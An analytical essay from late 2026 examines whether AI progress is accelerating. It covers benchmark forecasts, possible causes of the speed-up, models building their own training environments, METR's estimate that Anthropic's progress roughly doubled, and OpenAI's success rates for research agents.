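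Todd says he made forecasting errors because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old one and the new one. The new rate continued, and he would have done better by extending it, without predicting any further jump.

Another set of forecasts looks much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in one survey for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. They underestimated scores by about 13 points on computer use and 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So people who followed AI closely predicted 2025 fairly well, and the larger errors mostly concern 2026 or came from other groups.

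Even a spectacular benchmark result may not mean that progress sped up. Scores usually rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100 per cent, even if ability grows steadily. One way to correct for this is to use log-odds:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

FrontierMath then gives these rates:

| Period | Score | Rise in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, starting before o3's result | 2% → 40.7% | 0.29 |
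| 2025, starting from o3's result | 24% → 40.7% | 0.06 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 40.7% → 94% | 0.35 |

The same scores can support either a steady trend or a large jump, depending on where the 2025 figure starts. Progress in 2026 was about 20 per cent faster than in 2025 if that figure starts from the models available before o3, but more than five times as fast if it starts from the result OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024.

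Forecasts of real work have fared worse than forecasts of benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October 2026. Greenblatt had estimated only a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and ordinary company tasks. They probably disagree partly because Naam starts from an extrapolation of METR's horizons, at a success rate where those horizons are shorter.

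Epoch AI found something similar when it tried the best models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. If training environments resemble benchmarks more than jobs, better environments could cause a visible jump in the index but a much smaller improvement at work.

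### What caused the faster progress

The speed of progress alone can't show whether better environments were responsible. Several things changed at once in 2025 and 2026, and each should leave a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Pattern it should leave | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A larger pretrained model | A step up at one release, in most subjects, and then the old slope | Anthropic's models jumped with Mythos, then improved at about the earlier rate for two months |
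| More computing power overall | Faster growth in chips, followed by faster progress | Growth in new capacity has not sped up since 2024 |
| Longer thinking | A rising cost compared with paying a person | AI's cost stayed at about 3% of a person's on METR's tasks |
| Better environments | The biggest gains in newly covered kinds of work, even with the same pretrained model and compute | DeepSeek credits its 2026 post-training gains to better data and environments, but it also did more RL |
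| AI help with research | A slope that keeps getting steeper | Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed |

In one case, there is fairly good evidence that a larger pretrained model explains faster progress. When Anthropic released Mythos in spring 2026, the company's own version of the Epoch index showed six months of progress in three. Wiblin thinks the most likely reason is the model's size, since Mythos reportedly has about five times as many parameters as the Opus model before it. Training a model five times as large on the same amount of text takes five times the compute, which by Greenblatt's yardstick is worth seven months of progress. Some of that growth was already in the trend, but the increase in size could easily account for the three-month lead without better environments. Wiblin expects a similar jump every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model.

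Chip supply explains the speed-up less well. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A single company may still have increased its training compute much faster, by buying a larger share of the chips or moving them from other uses.

Longer thinking looks less important than it did. In January, Wiblin argued that it might explain more than half of the gains in 2025. He changed his mind after Redwood Research found that models' costs had stayed at about 3 per cent of what a person would charge for the same task. Models think for far longer than they used to, but mostly because people give them bigger tasks.

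AI help with research is the hardest cause to separate from better environments, because building environments is part of AI research. If Claude writes 10,000 good tasks and the next Claude improves by training on them, the gain can be attributed to either cause. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation of research, rather than more compute or other inputs, is a plausible explanation. Several explanations can be plausible at once, so meeting the threshold doesn't show which of them is right.

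Public data also allow more than one reading of the same curve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the doubling in speed to AI assistance and puts the speed-up at roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A forum user redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. In that version, the larger model accounts for part of the change, which leaves less to attribute to AI assistance or other causes.

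Tom Davidson studies whether AI could accelerate its own development. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through RL, rather than from more research effort. This supports the idea that companies found a productive method and are still benefiting from it, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tasks and how much from more training on the old ones.

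A laboratory could separate them by swapping parts, as Patel and Han did with recipes and web datasets. It would take last year's pretrained model and this year's, train each on last year's environments and on this year's, and use the same amount of RL compute every time. These are invented index scores for the four combinations:

| | Last year's environments | This year's environments |
|---|---|---|
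| Last year's pretrained model | 150 | 153 |
| This year's pretrained model | 155 | 164 |

The new environments add 3 points to the old model and 9 to the new one. Both figures are correct, because a better pretrained model can learn more from hard tasks, as Shen and colleagues found with chess. There may be no single answer to how much of a 14-point gain came from environments, but the experiment would show the range. To show that environments had pushed progress above trend, the laboratory would need to run the same comparison for the previous year and find that environments contributed less.

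No frontier developer has published such an experiment. Access to internal evidence may not settle the question either. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations could see the redacted material and were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

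## Whether AI that improves its own training data speeds itself up

A model that builds good data and environments helps train a better model, which can then build better data and environments. DeepSeek already works partly this way, since its models build tasks for their own training. But this loop doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because laboratories tend to make the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

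### When the loop speeds up

Call the time a laboratory needs to improve its model by a fixed amount a round. The length of a round then changes as follows:

next round = this round × growth in work ÷ growth in speed

Suppose the first round takes six months, and every further gain of the same size takes 30 per cent more work than the last. If the improved model lets the laboratory work 50 per cent faster, the second round takes 6 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 5.2 months. These are the first five rounds, in months, for that case and three others:

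| Extra speed from each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| None | 6.0 | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 17.1 |

Models improve in every row, but progress accelerates only in the first. In the second, the fifth round takes six months and would take 17 without the loop, yet an outsider would see only a steady trend. A laboratory can therefore depend heavily on models that build their own training data and still not see progress accelerate.

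The pattern in the first row can't continue forever, because it would fit an infinite number of rounds into 45 months. Some other limit, such as the time a training run takes, must eventually apply.

As a rough estimate from the curve that He and colleagues fitted to their RL experiments, halving a model's avoidable loss takes nearly five times as many environments. A laboratory that wanted to halve the loss in every round would need a builder nearly five times as productive each time, just to keep the rounds equally long. That is conceivable for simple environments, which have become much cheaper. But the laboratory would also need enough chips to train on nearly five times as many environments in each round, and a better builder doesn't supply those.

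### A gradual rise or a sudden threshold

Greenblatt accepted in September 2025 that this kind of loop could make progress faster than exponential, just as automating the rest of AI research could. But he expected its effect to grow gradually and be hard to see in overall progress, because models would help people build environments long before they could do it alone. He also saw little sign that the loop had sped up progress over the previous year. Some people instead expect the loop to start suddenly, once models can build good environments without help.

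A simple calculation supports him. Suppose building tasks takes two months of a six-month round, and whatever part of the building AI does takes no time at all:

| Share of the building done by AI | Length of the round | Speed compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5.0 months | 1.20 |
| 90% | 4.2 months | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.0 months | 1.50 |

Most of the benefit comes before the model can work alone. The total speedup can't exceed a factor of 1.5 unless AI also shortens the other four months.

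The best argument for a threshold is that the price of a task could fall suddenly. Suppose a model can generate a task for $1, but a person has to spend $100 worth of time checking it. If models become reliable enough to make the check unnecessary, the price falls from $101 to $1 at once, and a laboratory can afford about a hundred times as many tasks. But the laboratory also has to pay to train on them. Mercor's training run used $280 of compute per task, and at that rate the full cost per task falls from $381 to $281, or by about a quarter. A sudden jump in the supply of tasks would therefore cause a much smaller jump in what a laboratory can do with them, unless the new tasks were also much better.

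### The human-quality ceiling

In September 2026, Forethought examined whether a shortage of data would prevent a "software intelligence explosion". This is a period in which AI systems that can do AI research improve AI software very quickly, without needing many more chips. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity:** a laboratory needs more of what it already has, such as coding environments of the same difficulty.
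- **Quality:** it needs data that demonstrates the same skills to a higher standard, such as harder environments or an expert's full solution to a difficult problem.
- **Coverage:** it needs data on skills that its existing data doesn't show. For example, it may have many finished financial models in Excel but no record of how an analyst builds one.

Forethought is least worried about the quantity of data. Its forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on software progress, which means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data. Researchers need more experiments to make that progress, but they can reuse the same data in each one.

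Quality is harder. So far, laboratories have mostly improved their data by extracting existing expertise. They filter out bad web pages, pay specialists to demonstrate their work, and turn existing software into tasks. Forethought mentions OpenAI's "Project Mercury", which reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. These methods raise data towards what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data a laboratory could easily get from human experts or from things people have made.

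Above the ceiling, an AI system has nothing left to extract, so it would have to construct better demonstrations than any it has seen, mainly by thinking for a long time, which uses scarce compute. It would also have to design environments that teach models to write better software than any that exists. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Models already learn to outperform people in environments those people built. But Forethought expects progress to slow once, when data quality passes the ceiling.

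Successful research causes the coverage problem. Today's models work well with the transformer because millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs explain or use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such collection will exist for it. People could hire a few experts or train them from the original paper, but current models need far more examples than people do. An AI system might therefore fall behind human researchers in using techniques it invented, even if it matches them on older ones.

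Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. To deal with it, a laboratory could have AI write a large and varied collection of examples, or find ways for models to learn from fewer. Either would take effort that today's research doesn't require. The laboratory could avoid the tax by staying with familiar techniques, but it might miss better ones.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. The reasoning is that the slowdown is about the same in every round. Suppose that, in the first row of the earlier table, every round after the first takes 50 per cent longer because the laboratory has passed the human-quality ceiling. The rounds then take 6.0, 7.8, 6.8, 5.9 and 5.1 months. The second round is longer than the first, but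 each later round is 13 per cent shorter than the one before, as it would be without the slowdown.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by 20 per cent in every round, each round would be 4 per cent longer than the last (1.3 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.04), and progress would slow.

The handicap could grow if checking gets harder as models improve. People can't reliably label a sample of tasks that are beyond them, and an unreliable grader does the most damage on problems that a model rarely solves. But a stronger model is also a better checker, and a test suite or proof checker works just as well on superhuman work. In AI research, a laboratory can also train a model and see whether it improved. That test is slow and expensive, but it is hard to game if the laboratory measures the right things. So a constant handicap seems plausible for mathematics and programming, and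 less so for research judgement.

Forethought gives another reason to think the handicap is small. Data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling, yet software progress there plausibly hasn't slowed.

A bigger problem is that the argument assumes acceleration. It shows only that if rounds were already getting shorter, a constant handicap wouldn't change that. Forethought itself says a separate obstacle could "very plausibly" block an explosion, because some new methods help only when training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues found that two such changes accounted for most of the past efficiency gains they could explain. Forethought classes this obstacle as a shortage of compute, so its conclusion about data can be right even if the explosion never happens.

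If software progress were half as fast with a fixed supply of chips, the 50 per cent speed-up in the example would fall to about 22 per cent, which is half as much on a logarithmic scale. Each round would then be 6 per cent longer than the last instead of 13 per cent shorter.

The analysis also supports the case for rapid progress without breakthroughs less than it seems to. Forethought says that automating most jobs with today's methods would take a huge amount of data. It argues that AI researchers in a data centre would invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. It gives good reasons to think such an algorithm would work outside the data centre. For instance, the method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on one game can't play the other. But an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person would itself be a research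 breakthrough.

Laboratories are still at an earlier stage, where they have to use known methods to make models good enough to do AI research. Forethought is more cautious about this stage. If RL keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research, which could cause a significant delay. Someone could therefore accept Forethought's whole argument about the explosion and still doubt that better data alone will start it.

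### Progress at Anthropic

The best evidence about whether progress is speeding up inside a laboratory comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, over eleven weeks.

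METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are its main estimates:

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

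METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz points out that once Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate of progress. One could argue for that pattern using public models alone. The full data still fit a jump followed by somewhat faster progress than before.

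*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI help, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, AI help adds about 0.8 of a year's worth of progress each year and other causes add 0.2. If it is only 1.4 times as fast, AI help adds about 0.3.

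Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasons for the 80 per cent figure. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted much of that analysis too. Outsiders can examine the speed estimate fairly well but have to take most of the explanation on trust.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

AI help can double the pace of progress only if it makes researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains that AI research assistants can make training more efficient but can't make chips arrive sooner, so the whole speed-up in effective compute has to come from efficiency. If compute and efficiency normally contribute equally, efficiency has to grow three times as fast as usual for effective compute to grow twice as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

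Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, efficiency gains rise only with the square root of labour. Tripling them takes nine times as much labour:

overall speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(speed-up of labour)

Cotra's range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

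Earlier estimates were far lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a little later. After Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely, if the figure meant that AI was as useful as giving every employee four hours for each hour they worked. The formula turns these figures into overall progress as follows:

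| Speed-up of research labour | Source | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's figure for Mythos | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | Top of Cotra's starting range | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, informally | 2.2 times |

The staff reports match METR's estimate surprisingly well, but they are weak evidence. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI, and they may count work they wouldn't have done without it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right, the gradual rise Greenblatt predicted went much further in one year than he expected.

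A doubled rate doesn't by itself show that the loop will keep accelerating. In the opening table, a laboratory whose rounds shrank from six months to three and stayed there would also have doubled its speed. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main estimate compares two average rates, so it is weak evidence about whether the rate is still rising. But if ideas get harder to find, AI help has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new rate.

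### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the policy with the company's filings. To meet the threshold, the pace of progress must have doubled, which the policy distinguishes from a doubling of researchers' productivity. It must also seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

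That last condition resembles the first row of the opening table, in which every round is shorter than the one before, so Anthropic apparently expects the loop to keep speeding up. But in the filing, Anthropic bases its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed in current models. It doesn't say which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it doesn't think that model has met the threshold, though it calls this assessment uncertain.

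Companies have good reason to base decisions on expectations. Benchmark scores measure research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

The evidence from the summer put the acceleration close to the twofold threshold. Anthropic's August risk report estimated that it was below twofold and stated with fair confidence that the speed-up in 2025 had come mainly from causes other than AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's own figures, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards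 thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to emphasise the loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the company's core business plan. Investors may like to hear that the plan is working. However, a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors, and METR's estimate doesn't depend on the filing.

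### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about which research tasks its models can do. Its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

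In November, the company followed this with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The report estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
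| Work that would take 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

In seven months, the odds of success rose almost threefold on the shorter tasks and more than threefold on the longer ones. But staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, and OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. Success would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, while the figures would understate the improvement if researchers started giving agents harder tasks.

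The gap between 79 and 25 per cent matters because a research project needs many kinds of work, and a few weak areas can hold back the whole loop. If a project has ten equally long parts, and AI makes nine of them instant but can't help with the tenth, the project goes ten times as fast. If AI can't help with three, it goes only 3.3 times as fast. OpenAI said in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with measures of activity such as code written and experiments run.

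In a survey in the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its staff does as much as a full team without them, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people, far below the four- to tenfold speed-up that Cotra's calculation requires at Anthropic.

The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. Researchers might have imagined falling back on slightly older agents rather than working without any, which would make the best ones look less valuable. The question was also hypothetical, and OpenAI's progress may have sped up less than Anthropic's. Even so, the answer is a reason to be cautious about the highest estimates.

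### What these figures reveal about data and environments

None of this evidence measures the narrower loop in which models improve the data they train on. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw Anthropic's internal metrics on pretraining and RL, but METR's published findings don't separate better data from other research. The success rates in the EconoTimes article don't cover building training data or environments.

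Cotra's model suggests that automating the construction of data and environments can't explain the whole speed-up at Anthropic. If this work takes a third of all research labour and AI automates it completely, labour as a whole goes 1.5 times as fast, but overall progress speeds up by only about 11 per cent. If it takes half of all labour, progress speeds up by 21 per cent. Doubling the pace would require AI to speed up much of the remaining research too. The calculation may understate the effect of automation, because it includes only the time saved on tasks that people would have built anyway, and AI can also build hundreds of thousands of tasks that no laboratory would have paid people to write.

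The pattern of gains is consistent with a feedback loop that works best where results are easy to check. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest for developers to turn into training environments. Epoch AI cautions that work whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. But models can also check their own work while doing easily checked tasks, so faster progress on those tasks doesn't prove that better environments caused it.

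DeepSeek's reports are still the most direct public evidence about the narrower loop, but they don't show whether each generation of models makes the next improvement come sooner. A laboratory could find out by recording, for each generation, how many hours of human work and how much compute it takes to build a useful environment. The loop would be speeding up if these amounts fell faster than the number of environments needed for each further gain rose.
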